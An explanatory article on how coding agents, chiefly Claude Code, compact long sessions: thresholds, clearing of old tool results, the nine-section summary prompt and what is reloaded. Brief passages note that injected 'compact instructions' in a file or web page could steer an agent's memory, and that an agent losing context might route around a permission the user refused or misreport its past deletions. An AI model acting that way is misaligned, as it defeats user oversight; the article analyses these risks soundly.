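# Automatic context compaction in coding and computer-use agents

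## What compaction does and why long-running agents need it

Context compaction lets an AI agent keep working after its session has outgrown the amount of text its language model can read at once. The software around the model replaces the older part of the session with a shorter version, usually a model-written summary. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do this automatically, as do agents that operate a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. The agent can no longer see anything the shorter version leaves out, even details of what it did an hour earlier.

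### How a session fills up

An agent consists of a model, which produces text, and a harness, an ordinary program that runs the tools, stores the conversation and builds each request to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact in Codex. The harness sends the model the user's message, along with instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, such as a request to print a file. If it calls a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model stops calling tools, and a single user message can lead to hundreds of calls.

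The model retains nothing between requests. According to Anthropic's documentation on prompt caching, Claude Code therefore sends the full context every time, which consists of the standing instructions, the project's rules, and every earlier message and tool result, followed by the new message. If the agent opens a file in the first minute, every later request includes its contents, whether or not they are still relevant.

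Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once. Bolin points out that the window covers the model's output as well as its input. With a window of 200,000 tokens, a history of 195,000 tokens leaves room for an answer of 5,000.

### A sample session

In the following invented session, a developer has a coding agent repair a web shop's payment code. The project's migrations folder holds the scripts that alter its database, and "pushing" means sending finished code to the team's shared repository. The right-hand column lists what someone could still find out from the disk without the conversation.

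| Event | What happens | What the disk shows afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | The user asks the agent to fix a failing payment test | The test, but not the request |
| B | The user tells the agent not to touch the migrations folder and to ask before pushing | Nothing |
| C | The agent reads twelve files | The files |
| D | The agent's first fix fails | Nothing, once the agent has undone it |
| E | The agent deletes a cache directory | A missing directory, but not who removed it |
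| F | The user corrects the agent's choice of library | The new library in the code, but not the reason |
| G | The agent edits three files | The edits |
| H | The tests pass and a push is pending | Code that nobody has pushed, but not why it is waiting |

The session totals 167,000 tokens, made up of 20,000 for the start-up text (instructions, tool definitions, project rules), 90,000 for file reads, 45,000 for test logs, and 12,000 for dialogue and edits. Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a simulated Claude Code session, has about 7,850 tokens of start-up text, four source files of 1,100 to 2,400 tokens each, a test run of 1,200 and a user request of 45. There the start-up text is slightly larger than the four files together. The payment project has much longer test logs and more and larger files, and its file reads make up more than half of the total. In both sessions the user's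 words take up very little of the context. Event B might take thirty tokens, and its size does not show that it is more important than a page of test output.

### Why harnesses shorten the history early

If a harness lets the history keep growing, the session eventually stops. *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026), Earendil's explanation of the coding agent, traces a conversation until a request fails with the error "Request exceeds the maximum size". By then it is too late to have the model summarise the whole history, because the summary request would have to contain all of it. According to *Context Compaction Theory* by Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), this is why Codex starts its summary at a token count below the context window's limit, while the conversation still fits.

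Cost becomes a problem well before the session reaches the error. Suppose the sample session takes fifty requests and each one adds 3,000 tokens. The first request carries 20,000 tokens and the last carries 167,000. Together, the fifty requests carry 4,675,000 tokens, twenty-eight times what the session contains. Doubling the number of requests to a hundred would multiply the total by 3.6, to 16.85 million.

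Providers reduce this repeated processing with a prompt cache. They store the results of processing the beginning of a request and reuse them when the next request begins identically. Bolin writes that cache hits make the work of running the model grow linearly with the conversation's length instead of quadratically. In the sample session, only the 3,000 new tokens in each request need full processing after a cache hit, and the provider bills the rest at a lower rate. Anthropic's cache entries expire after five minutes or one hour without use, depending on the settings.

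The match has to be exact from the first token onward, so a change in the middle of the history means that everything after it must be reprocessed. Codex avoids such changes where it can. For example, when the working directory changes, it appends a message about the new directory instead of editing the old one. Compaction can't avoid them. Earendil notes that even the recent messages that Pi keeps word for word need reprocessing, because the text before them has changed. Deleting a few old items has the same effect. When Claude Code drops old images from a request, the provider has to reprocess the conversation from the earliest affected message, so Claude Code removes images in batches, which makes one turn per batch slow.

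To get a summary, Claude Code resends the existing instructions, tools and history with the summarising instruction at the end, so that the request can still read from the cache. If the user has been away for longer than the cache lasts, the provider has to process the whole history again, which is why Anthropic says compaction costs the most when somebody resumes an old session.

Shortening the history makes it cheaper to send again, but each cut discards stored computation. This favours rare, large cuts over constant trimming. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested a pruning rule in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The rule acts only if it would free at least 20,000 tokens.

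Developers also shorten histories because models use long inputs less well. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a post from September 2025, uses the term "context rot" for the decline in a model's ability to recall information accurately as its window fills. The post attributes this gradual decline partly to the architecture, in which every token can relate to every other one, so n tokens form n² pairs. Between its first request and its last, the sample session grows about eightfold and its number of pairs about seventyfold. The post also cites training data, in which short sequences are more common than long ones. The importance of context rot for current models is less clear than that of the other two reasons. Salle and colleagues saw no measurable change in scores when they moved the compaction point between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens for two models with million-token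 windows.

### Clearing, summarising and writing to a file

Harnesses can handle context growth in three ways. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), an Anthropic guide for developers, distinguishes them most clearly. Its example is a research agent that reads eight documents of about 41,000 tokens each, about 329,000 in total, and must carry its findings into a second session.

Clearing replaces the content of old tool results with a short placeholder and leaves the rest of the message list unchanged. The record of each call stays, so the model can still see that it opened a document and can open it again. If the harness cleared every file read and test log in the sample session, it would remove 135,000 of the 167,000 tokens. The user's rule in event B, the correction in event F, and the command that deleted the cache directory would all remain word for word. The method relies on the agent being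 able to fetch the cleared results again. The agent can reread the twelve files, but it could only recover the log of the failed fix by breaking the code again.

Summarising condenses the whole conversation, including user messages, the model's replies, tool calls, tool results and any earlier summary, into one new text. It is the only one of the three operations that also shrinks the dialogue. It also puts event B at risk, because the rule survives only if the summary includes it.

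The agent can also write notes to a memory file outside the conversation. In He's guide, the model triggers this with a tool call, whereas clearing and summarising start when a token count passes a limit. Writing a note frees no context space by itself, but the note survives both compaction and the end of the session. It only helps if the harness later loads the file or the agent opens it.

The term "compaction" is not used consistently. Anthropic's 2025 post counts clearing as a light form of compaction, while He treats the two as separate tools. The narrower usage is more helpful, because clearing leaves the user's sentences intact and a summary rewrites them. Tirmazi and colleagues make the same distinction mathematically, between selection algorithms, which can only keep or drop existing items, and generation algorithms, which can write any text that fits the space limit, including anything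 selection could produce. They prove that for certain sets of questions, selection needs more space than generation to answer equally well, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of items. However, a kept item is a true copy, whereas a model can make a mistake when it writes a summary, and *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) observes that the mistake becomes a permanent part of the memory.

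### A retention policy for the agent's own actions

Clearing rules, summarisation prompts and memory files together determine what information about its own past an agent can use later. Hardly anyone calls them a retention policy when designing them, but they do the same job as an organisation's retention policy, which sets out which records to keep, for how long and where.

Harnesses often store the full transcript of a session on disk, as Tirmazi and colleagues point out, but the model reads only what the harness sends. After a compaction, the harness sends the summary, so the model can lose details that the transcript still holds. They calculate that writing a fresh 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history for each question would cost $8 for input and $5 for output at Claude Fable 5 prices, and that writing each summary would take about 26 minutes. Caching could reduce the input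 cost but not the output cost. An agent could instead search the stored transcript for one detail, but only if the harness tells it where the file is and it suspects that there is something to look for. *What to Keep, What to Forget* makes the general point that an unlimited store is of no use to an agent that can read only a few thousand tokens of it, so retrieval becomes the bottleneck.

Losses also accumulate. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes how a summary becomes both the agent's only available record of the history it replaced and the material for the next summary. If the first summary of the sample session leaves out event E, the second cannot restore it. If a user then asks whether the agent deleted anything, the agent may sincerely but incorrectly answer no.

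The summariser has to choose what to keep without knowing what will come up. In the formal model of Tirmazi and colleagues, the compacted text is fixed before the question arrives. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) objects that what survives depends on what the summariser judges important at that moment, which may not match what the agent needs later. Salle and colleagues stress that an agent can reread its files, but a rule that exists only in the conversation is gone once a summary omits it. The edits of event G are safe on disk regardless, but if the summary omits event B, the agent could push code that the user wanted to see first. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tests for this kind of loss.

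### Five questions to ask of any agent

Agents differ in nearly every detail of how they compact, but the answers to five questions are enough to work out what would become of events A to H in any of them:

1. What sets compaction off? It may be a token count, a command from the user or an error from the provider.
2. Who writes the replacement? It may be the model that did the work, another model, or a fixed rule with no model involved.
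3. What does the summarisation prompt tell the writer to keep?
4. What does the harness reload from disk afterwards, such as project rules, recent files or notes?
5. Where does the full record survive, and can the agent get at it?

### Where the answers come from, and how they mislead

Company documentation is the easiest source to use, but it goes out of date without notice. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 post that Claude Code continues after a compaction with the summary and the five most recently accessed files. In its current documentation on the context window, Anthropic instead writes that Claude Code re-reads up to five files that the agent has read or edited, starting with the most recently modified. For a file over 5,000 tokens, it restores only the path. The three files of event G come first under the newer rule, whereas under the older wording, files that the agent only read briefly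 near the end could take their places.

Outsiders sometimes examine closed-source products and publish what they find, but each analysis covers only one version, and its author has nobody to ask about it. barazany.dev's *Claude Code's Compaction Engine* describes the same step differently, with the five most recently read files and a total cap of 50,000 tokens. The documented rule limits each file to 5,000 tokens, so five files can't exceed 25,000 and the cap would never take effect. Perhaps the rule changed between versions, or perhaps the code contains a limit that does nothing.

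Open code is mostly safer to rely on, but some important parts may come from outside the repository. Bolin wrote in January 2026 that the instructions for each model sit in the Codex repository and ship with the program. By September, *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, found that Codex receives these prompts from a server and uses the bundled copy as a fallback, so someone reading the repository may not be seeing the prompts in use.

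Even a correct description of the settings may not match what happens in use. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) set Claude Code's compaction window to 110,000 tokens for one group of models and measured a median of 78,000 when compaction started. Bugs can also cause a mismatch. In March 2026 Anthropic shipped a change that was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the program instead cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session, and Claude carried on "increasingly without memory of why it had chosen to do what it was doing". The change had passed human and automated code review and several layers of tests, and Anthropic's engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

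## Claude Code: when it clears old results and when it compacts

Claude Code shortens a session in steps, starting with those that take the least compute. It keeps very long outputs out of the context, then deletes old tool results, and has a model write a summary only when the window is nearly full. Anthropic documents this order but few of the specific numbers. Most of them come from outsiders who read the program's source code after Anthropic published it by mistake.

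### How outsiders came to read the code

On 31 March 2026, the security researcher Chaofan Shou found that version 2.1.88 of Claude Code contained a source map, a debugging file that let anyone recover the original source code. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026), people had copied all of the code to GitHub within hours. The Hacker News (2026) reports that it contained nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines. Anthropic confirmed the leak and blamed "human error" in packaging the release.

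*Inside Claude Code's Compaction System* studies Claude Code without the leak, reconstructing the mechanism from the compressed program that every user installs. It finds the same early removal of bulky tool outputs, followed by a summary near the limit. This method works for any version, but a compressed program normally lacks the developers' comments, and the comments in the leaked source contain some of the most useful figures. *Harness Engineering* relied on a circulated copy of the source, and notes that a similar study of thirteen agents left out Claude Code because Anthropic had not published the code.

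The leaked source is good evidence of what version 2.1.88 could do, but weaker evidence of what a particular user's copy did, because Anthropic switches many features on and off from its servers. Most of the detail below comes from *Auto-Compaction* and *Micro-Compaction*, two chapters of an online book, and *Context Compaction in Claude Code*, a blog post. All three appear to describe the same files, so when they agree on a number, it shows little more than that they copied it correctly.

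Their interpretations need more caution than their numbers. For example, *Auto-Compaction* infers from a logging event named `tengu_autocompact_command` in version 2.1.100 that Anthropic had just added the `/compact` command, but the same chapter describes people using `/compact` in version 2.1.88. The event more likely belongs to `/autocompact`, which sets how full the context may get.

### Long results go to disk

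When a tool returns more than 50,000 characters, Claude Code saves the full result to a file and gives the model only the file's path and a preview of about 2,000 characters, according to *Context Compaction in Claude Code*. At roughly four characters per token, the preview takes 500 tokens instead of at least 12,500. A second limit of 200,000 characters applies to all the results in one message combined, so that tools running in parallel can't fill the context together. Neither limit involves a model call. The model gets a note that the output was too large, but the post doesn't mention any notice to the user.

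File reads are exempt from the 50,000-character limit because the agent would need another file read to open the saved copy. They have their own size limit. In the sample session, the step therefore leaves the twelve files of event C unchanged but may shorten the test logs. If the log of the failed fix in event D is long enough, Claude Code saves a complete copy to disk. The agent can still lose track of that copy, because its path is in the tool result, and Claude Code's next step deletes the contents of old tool results.

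### Old results are the next to go

Claude Code clears old results in one of two ways, depending on the state of the prompt cache. Both apply to the results of file reads, shell commands, searches, web requests, edits and file writes.

While the cache is still warm, an ordinary deletion would invalidate much of it. *Micro-Compaction* describes how version 2.1.88 avoids this. The harness leaves its own copy of the conversation unchanged and sends Anthropic's server an instruction to delete certain results from the cached text. The server deletes them and can keep using the rest of the cache. The harness has to repeat its earlier deletions in the same places in each later request so that the server can rebuild the same text. This kind of clearing starts when the number of clearable results passes a limit. Anthropic remotely sets both this limit and the number of recent results to keep, so neither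 can be determined from the source code alone.

If more than 60 minutes have passed since the model's last message, Claude Code edits the conversation itself. It keeps the five most recent tool results and replaces the content of older ones with "[Old tool result content cleared]". The 60 minutes match the longer of the two cache lifetimes, which Anthropic counts from the last request or response. The cache has expired by then, so clearing the results doesn't invalidate a usable cache, and it makes the next request cheaper.

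Neither method calls a model, and neither account describes a message to the user. After idle clearing, the program suppresses its usual warning that the context is filling up, because there is room again. After a lunch break, a user may find that the agent needs to reread files it had open that morning. The idle rule is off by default in the leaked code and Anthropic turns it on remotely, so it is unclear how many users this affected in spring 2026.

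After an idle hour, version 2.1.88 also clears the model's stored reasoning from all but the latest turn. This feature probably caused the March 2026 bug, in which Claude Code kept clearing the reasoning on every turn.

Claude Code still had the clearing step in a version later than the leaked one. In *CTXAgent*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code 2.1.301 through a proxy that logged every request, and they list trimming tool results and summarising as its ways of handling a full context.

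Suppose that in the sample session the agent ran the tests three times, with 15,000 tokens of output each time, and the user then left for more than an hour. Clearing keeps the five most recent results: the final test run, the three edits of event G and the deletion of the cache directory in event E. It removes the contents of the twelve files from event C and the first two test logs, including the error messages of event D. That takes out 120,000 tokens and leaves a context of 47,000. The user's request, rule and correction (events A, B and F) remain word for word. The call that made the failed edit also stays, so the context would still show that the first fix failed, but perhaps not why.

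### The threshold for full compaction

When clearing doesn't free enough space, Claude Code compacts. It compares the conversation's token count with a threshold, and *Auto-Compaction* prints the code that calculates it. The calculation first reserves 20,000 tokens of the window for the summary itself. According to a comment in the source, 99.99% of summaries fit within 17,387 tokens, so the reserve is almost always enough. It then subtracts another 13,000 tokens as a buffer for whatever the current turn adds before compaction starts:

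200,000 − 20,000 − 13,000 = 167,000

The sample session is this size, so it would compact at event H, with the push still pending. For a window of one million tokens, the same subtraction gives 967,000. *Context Compaction*, another reading of the code, also gives this figure.

Anthropic itself now gives the figure of about 967,000 tokens. It appears in the description of Haiku 5.5 but applies to every model with a default window of one million tokens. The match suggests that the 33,000-token figure from the leaked code still holds for these models. For the smaller window, Anthropic says compaction happens at 200,000 tokens, but the formula gives 167,000. The defaults in the table come from documentation that covers versions up to at least 2.1.304.

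| Session | Default according to Anthropic | Window minus 33,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fable models, Sonnet 5 and later, Opus 4.7 and later, Haiku 5.5 | About 967,000 | 967,000 |
| The same models with the one-million window switched off | The 200,000 boundary | 167,000 |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 without the extended window | The 200,000 boundary | 167,000 |
| A model name that Claude Code doesn't recognise | The assumed window, usually 200,000 | 167,000 |
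| Sessions in Anthropic's cloud | "As the conversation approaches the model's limit" | Depends on the model |

For any other session, Anthropic's general rule is that Claude Code compacts when the conversation reaches the model's context limit. Taken literally, this would leave no room for a summary. The formula in the leaked code subtracts 33,000 tokens from the window. For the 110,000-token window in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, it predicts compaction at 77,000 tokens, close to the study's median of 78,000. So Claude Code may well compact 33,000 tokens before the window Anthropic describes is full, whether that window is a default or the user's choice. This is one measurement on one group of models, but somebody planning around a 200,000-token window is safer expecting compaction at 167,000.

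Some companies reach Claude through their own gateway, a server that passes requests on to the provider. If the gateway uses its own name for a model with a one-million-token window, Claude Code may not recognise the name, assume a window of 200,000 tokens, and compact about five times earlier than it needs to. It warns the user about this assumption at startup.

### Why guides give 75%, 83% or 95%

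The 83% figure comes from dividing 167,000 by 200,000, which gives 83.5%. It was correct for the leaked version with a 200,000-token window. With a one-million-token window, the same rule gives 96.7%.

The 95% figure comes from Anthropic. A copy of its older list of settings, *Environment variables*, gives "approximately 95% capacity" as the default. An early version may have compacted at that point, or the description may never have been exact. In version 2.1.88, the figure was wrong for the 200,000-token window.

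The origin of the 75% figure is harder to find. It may come from the warning that version 2.1.88 shows at 147,000 tokens, 20,000 before compaction. That is 73.5% of the window, so a user who mistook the warning for compaction would put the threshold at about 75%.

A comment in the source gives the threshold as about 93%, which is a percentage of the 180,000 tokens that remain after the output reserve. The variable `CLAUDE_AUTOCOMPACT_PCT_OVERRIDE`, which makes compaction start earlier, is also a percentage of those 180,000 tokens. If a user sets it to 50, compaction starts at 90,000 tokens, or 45% of the full window. Setting it to 95 has no effect, because that gives 171,000 tokens and the program uses the default threshold when it is lower.

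### What happens at the threshold

The leaked version first looks for an existing summary. During the session, a background process can have the model maintain a file of notes about the work. If the notes are usable, Claude Code replaces the older messages with them and keeps between 10,000 and 40,000 tokens of recent conversation word for word. *Context Compaction in Claude Code* calls this a free summary because it needs no model call at that moment, but the background process has already made model calls to write the notes.

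If the feature is off, the notes are empty or the result would still be too long, Claude Code asks the model for a full summary of the conversation. The user sees a "compacting" status while this runs, which takes five to ten seconds or longer. *TraceLab* (2026) found a compaction in only 4.5% of the Claude sessions it examined.

An experimental feature called context collapse can replace this arrangement. It starts condensing the history at 162,000 tokens (90% of the 180,000 available) and blocks further growth at 171,000 (95%). Ordinary compaction would interrupt this process at 167,000 tokens, so version 2.1.88 turns ordinary compaction off whenever context collapse is active.

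### When a request is already too long

The provider rejects a request that exceeds the model's context window. This can happen when a single large result pushes the conversation past the limit before Claude Code has compacted it, or when Claude Code assumes a larger window than the model has. Claude Code can then run an emergency compaction, which calls a model in the same way as ordinary compaction. If Claude Code doesn't recognise the model's name, users can set a variable so that only this error triggers compaction. According to Anthropic, this works only if Claude Code recognises the error message, and some gateways reword it.

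If the summary request is too long as well, Claude Code drops the oldest part of the conversation and tries again, up to three times. If the error includes the number of tokens over the limit, it drops just enough of the oldest exchanges to remove the excess. Otherwise it drops the oldest fifth of the exchanges. The dropped part isn't sent to the model that writes the summary, so changing the summarisation prompt can't preserve it.

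In the sample session, the oldest part contains event A and quite possibly event B. This kind of rescue would remove the user's request and the rule about pushing before any of the test output. The reading describes no notice of what the program has dropped. The user sees a message only if all the retries fail, and it advises going back a few messages and trying again.

### The stop after repeated failures

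Compaction can't shrink some conversations enough. They may contain long attachments or instructions that return after every compaction and immediately put the context back over the threshold. Until March 2026, Claude Code kept retrying compaction in these cases. According to a source code comment dated 10 March, 1,279 sessions had at least 50 failed compactions in a row, and one had 3,272. Together these sessions wasted about 250,000 model calls a day.

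After three consecutive failures, version 2.1.88 stops trying to compact automatically for the rest of the session. A success before then resets the count. The program records the stop in its log, but *Auto-Compaction* doesn't describe any on-screen message, so the user may notice only that compaction no longer happens. The user has little time to react, because the hard limit is 177,000 tokens, only 10,000 above the threshold, and one of the sample session's test logs would take up more than that gap. The user can still run `/compact` by hand.

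Version 2.1.100 added a second stop for when compaction succeeds but the context soon fills up again. If the context refills within three turns of a compaction three times in a row, Claude Code stops and shows the user the message "Autocompact is thrashing".

### What the user can change

Users can choose their own compaction window between 100,000 and 1,000,000 tokens. Claude Code never lets it exceed the model's context window. There are four places to set it, listed here from the strongest to the weakest:

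| Control | Where it applies | What overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| The variable `CLAUDE_CODE_AUTO_COMPACT_WINDOW` | Every session that starts with it | Nothing, if the value is usable |
| The option `--autocompact` at launch | That launch | The variable |
| The command `/autocompact`, for example `/autocompact 500k` | The current model, in this session and later ones | The variable, the launch option, or a window in a higher-priority settings file |
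| The setting `autoCompactWindow` | Every model | All of the above |

An organisation's administrators can fix a window in managed settings, which override a developer's own settings files. The `/autocompact` command then saves the developer's choice but displays a message that it has no effect. The launch option overrides the managed window. According to Anthropic, setting windows for individual models requires version 2.1.288, and in earlier versions the command changed the window for every model. If the same variable is set in both the shell and a settings file, Claude Code uses the value in the file, according to Anthropic's *Environment variables*.

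`/autocompact 200` means 200,000 tokens, but setting the variable to 200 means 200 tokens, so the two formats are easy to mix up. If the variable is set to 200, current versions warn the user and raise the value to the minimum of 100,000. The code that *Auto-Compaction* reproduces from version 2.1.88 has no minimum, so a value of 200 would have put the threshold below zero.

A smaller window can save money. Busch and colleagues compared Claude Code's default with an explicit 200,000-token window, using Claude Opus 5.5, and their percentages imply that the default cost about 29% more. The smaller window's disadvantage is that Claude Code summarizes more of the session.

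A subagent, a helper that works in its own context and returns only a short report, can have its own compaction window. Handing a large search to a subagent also keeps the files it reads out of the main conversation. If a subagent had read most of the twelve files in the sample session, the main session might have ended well below the threshold.

Claude Code also compacts conversations that the user has left idle, and the `idleCompaction` setting controls when. Unlike idle clearing, the summary includes the user's own messages. Version 2.1.100 contained a seemingly related feature called cold compaction, which was off by default. *Auto-Compaction* interprets it as compaction postponed to a better moment.

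Compacting by hand gives the user more control over what is kept. Anthropic suggests running `/compact` with a focus, such as a particular bug fix, before a long new task. The `/rewind` command can summarise only the part of the conversation before or after a chosen message. The `/clear` command starts again without the old conversation, which suits unrelated work.

Users can also turn automatic compaction off. In version 2.1.88, `DISABLE_AUTO_COMPACT=1` stops automatic compaction but leaves `/compact` available, while `DISABLE_COMPACT=1` disables both. *Disable Claude Code Auto-Compaction* describes two more ways: setting `autoCompactEnabled` to false in the configuration file, or installing a script that runs before each compaction and can block it. The script can first check a condition, such as whether the user has saved their notes. Without automatic compaction, the history stays complete,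 but the session ends with an error when it reaches the limit unless the user has compacted it by hand.

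## Claude Code: what the summary must contain and what is reloaded

When Claude Code compacts a conversation, the model that did the work also writes the summary, following a fixed prompt that requires nine sections. The harness then starts a new context with the summary and adds material from disk, such as the project's instructions and a few recent files.

The fullest copy of the prompt is in *source dump of claude code*, an unofficial copy of the program's code that was online by April 2026. The code's exact version is unknown. *Claude Code Context Management Research*, based on the prompts in version 2.1.79 (March 2026), lists the same nine sections, and barazany.dev, which used Claude to analyse the leaked code, also reports nine.

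### A ban on tools, then a draft

The summary prompt begins with an instruction not to call tools. The model has tools only because the summary request reuses the cached beginning of earlier requests. According to barazany.dev, Anthropic tried a separate system prompt for summarising, but 98% of those requests missed the cache.

The model gets a single turn to write the summary. If it uses that turn for a tool call, the harness rejects the call, receives no summary and falls back on a second request. According to a comment in the *source dump of claude code*, this happened 2.79% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.01% with version 4.5, when the prompt had only a weaker ban on tool calls at the end. The developers then put a stronger ban at the top, with a warning about the consequences.

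Without tools, the model can't compare its summary with the disk. In the sample session, it can't check whether the cache directory from event E still exists or which files have changed. It has only the conversation, minus any old tool results that Claude Code has already cleared. *Harness Engineering* adds that Claude Code first replaces images with a short marker, so the summary can describe a screenshot only as far as the surrounding text does. Replacing images would change the history and break the match with the prompt cache, so this step may apply only to the fallback request.

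The model then writes a draft, working through the conversation in order. It notes the user's requests, its own approach, decisions, file names, code, edits and errors, paying special attention to places where the user told it to do something differently. The harness deletes the draft before the summary enters the new context, so any detail that appears only in the draft is lost. *Claude Code Context Management Research* describes a version in which the draft only has to cover everything briefly, and the details go straight into the summary.

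### The nine sections

| Section | Required content |
|---|---|
| 1. Primary request and intent | All of the user's explicit requests, in detail |
| 2. Key technical concepts | The technologies, frameworks and ideas in the discussion |
| 3. Files and code | Files the agent examined, changed or created, with code and the reason each one matters |
| 4. Errors and fixes | Each error, its fix and any feedback from the user |
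| 5. Problem solving | Solved problems and unfinished troubleshooting |
| 6. All user messages | Every user message that isn't a tool result |
| 7. Pending tasks | Work that the user has explicitly assigned and that remains open |
| 8. Current work | What the agent was doing just before the summary, with file names and code |
| 9. Next step (optional) | The next action, if it follows from the latest request, with exact quotes |

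Event B is most likely to survive in section 6, which requires a list of the user's messages but not their exact wording. Only section 9 requires word-for-word quotation, and the reason stated in the prompt is to avoid drift in how the model interprets its task. A rule in section 6 can drift in the same way. "Ask before pushing" might become "the user wants to review the changes", and a later agent could consider that request satisfied once the user has looked at one file.

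Anthropic's May 2026 documentation describes the summary but leaves out sections 5, 6 and 9. Someone who relied on it wouldn't know that the model has to list every user message.

Section 9 also limits what the agent may do next. If the agent has finished the last task, the summary may list further steps only if the user explicitly asked for them. The agent should check with the user before starting on a side issue or returning to an old, completed request.

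All nine sections must fit into the 20,000 tokens that Claude Code reserves for the summary. The sample session contains 147,000 tokens besides its start-up text, so the summary must be at least seven times shorter. A session that fills a one-million-token window up to its threshold has about 947,000 tokens to summarise, so its summary must be at least 47 times shorter. A larger window therefore delays the loss of detail, but each summary keeps a smaller share of it.

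The prompt in the *source dump of claude code* has no special instruction to copy the list of user messages from one summary into the next, so event B is at risk again at every compaction.

### What no section requires by name

None of the nine sections covers commands with lasting effects, such as deleting a directory, installing a package or changing a database. The opening of the prompt directs the model's attention to its previous actions, and the draft must include file edits. But event E was a successful deletion, so it isn't an error, a file edit or a pending task. A careful model may mention it under problem solving, but a model could leave it out and still follow the prompt.

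The required sections also omit refused permissions. Claude Code can ask the user to approve a command before it runs. A user who declines expresses a wish without typing a message, and section 6 excludes the refusal if the harness records it as a tool result. After compaction, the agent may request the same command again, which is harmless if the user sees the same dialog, but it might instead find another way to do what the user refused. The agent may also read an approval too broadly, because "The user approved the push" could refer to one push or to all later ones, and no section requires the summary to specify which.

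The prompt also leaves little room for failed approaches. Section 4 pairs each error with a fix, but the agent in event D undid its first attempt. Unless the summary explains why that attempt failed, the agent may try it again.

These gaps are in the text from April 2026 or earlier, and Anthropic has probably edited the prompt since. *claude code system prompts* lists it at 1,121 tokens in version 2.1.114, from 17 April. Piebald's *Claude Code System Prompts*, which extracts prompts from the program, gives 1,201 tokens for version 2.1.186, from 22 June. The extra 80 tokens, enough for two or three sentences, might close one of these gaps or concern something else. The general arrangement had not changed, since Piebald still lists the ban on tools and a separate prompt for summarising only recent messages.

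### How a user can steer the summary

The most direct way to control what the summary keeps is to add a focus to the `/compact` command. Anthropic says the summary then keeps what the user chooses instead of what the automatic pass selects as important. In the *source dump of claude code*, the effect is more modest because the harness adds the user's text after the nine sections, which all still apply. In the sample session, a user could ask the model to quote the rule about pushing and list every command that deleted something. This would cover events B and E, but the user would have to run `/compact` before automatic compaction starts.

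Users can also write standing instructions for compaction in CLAUDE.md, the project's instruction file for the agent, under a heading such as "Compact Instructions". *Inside Claude Code's Compaction System* reports that Claude Code appends this text to every summarisation prompt. In the *source dump of claude code*, the prompt instead tells the model to follow any summarising instructions in the context, which already includes CLAUDE.md. The two accounts may describe different versions.

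The simpler mechanism has a security weakness because the prompt does not restrict where the instructions may come from. A file or web page with a similar heading could influence what the agent remembers. Standing instructions also can't preserve everything. One of the prompt's examples is an instruction to include file contents word for word, but the file reads in the sample session take up 90,000 tokens, more than four times the space reserved for the summary.

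Hooks, which are scripts that Claude Code runs at fixed points, offer some control that doesn't depend on the model. As the previous section explained, a hook that runs before compaction can block it until a condition is met. *Harness Engineering* found no hook for the moment after compaction in its July 2026 snapshot of Claude Code, though Codex had one, and Anthropic may have added one since. However, barazany.dev reports that Claude Code runs session hooks again after compaction, so a hook that runs at the start of a session could print the team's rules into each new context.

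Finally, `/rewind` offers two ways to summarise only part of the conversation, "Summarize from here" and "Summarize up to here". The *source dump of claude code* has two shorter prompts, labelled "from" and "up_to", that almost certainly belong to these options:

- **From here:** Earlier messages stay as they are, and the summary covers only what follows. In the sample session, a user who starts from event C keeps the original request and the rule about pushing word for word, while the bulky file reads and test logs shrink. The beginning of the request doesn't change either, so the prompt cache should remain usable up to that point.
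- **Up to here:** The summary covers the earlier part, and newer messages follow it unchanged. The model doesn't see those newer messages while it writes. Its last two sections therefore describe the completed work and the background that a reader would need to continue.

Neither of the shorter prompts mentions standing instructions. The model may still follow these instructions if it notices them in CLAUDE.md, but repeating them is safer for a user who depends on them.

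### Session notes in place of a new summary

When the leaked version compacts from its session notes, it doesn't use the nine-section prompt. The new context holds those notes and the latest 10,000 to 40,000 tokens of conversation.

This changes which events could be lost. If the sample session again has three test logs of 15,000 tokens each, the unchanged part at its upper limit would hold the final log, the edits of event G, the correction in event F and probably the deletion in event E. At the lower limit, the final log alone would fill it. Events A and B are too far back in either case, so they are preserved only if the notes include them.

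Notes have an advantage over a late summary because the model can record a rule soon after the user states it, before 100,000 tokens of files and logs have followed. But the requirement to list all user messages is part of the nine-section prompt, so when the notes are used instead, whether event B survives depends on the instructions for keeping them.

### What Claude Code puts back

After the model writes the summary, the harness rebuilds the rest of the context. barazany.dev gives this order: a compaction marker, the summary, recent files, skills, tool definitions, the output of session hooks and CLAUDE.md. *Inside Claude Code's Compaction System* adds the agent's to-do list and the state of any plan it was working from. The harness restores these items, so the model doesn't have to remember them.

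**Instructions and memory.** Compaction leaves the system prompt unchanged because it isn't part of the conversation. According to Anthropic, Claude Code then rereads the CLAUDE.md file in the project's main folder from disk, along with any general rules and the auto memory, which holds the agent's own notes from earlier sessions. It loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the memory's index file, whichever comes first. A rule that the user adds to CLAUDE.md during a session should therefore be there after compaction.

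Some rules apply only to certain paths, and a subfolder can have its own CLAUDE.md. Claude Code loads these when the agent first accesses a matching file. They become part of the conversation, so they are lost when compaction summarises it. Claude Code reloads them when the agent next reads, writes or edits a matching file. If the payment project keeps its warning about migrations in the migrations folder, the agent won't see the warning after compaction until it opens a file there. A shell command that changes the folder may not reload the warning. If a rule must stay in context after compaction, Anthropic advises removing its path restriction or moving it to the main CLAUDE.md.

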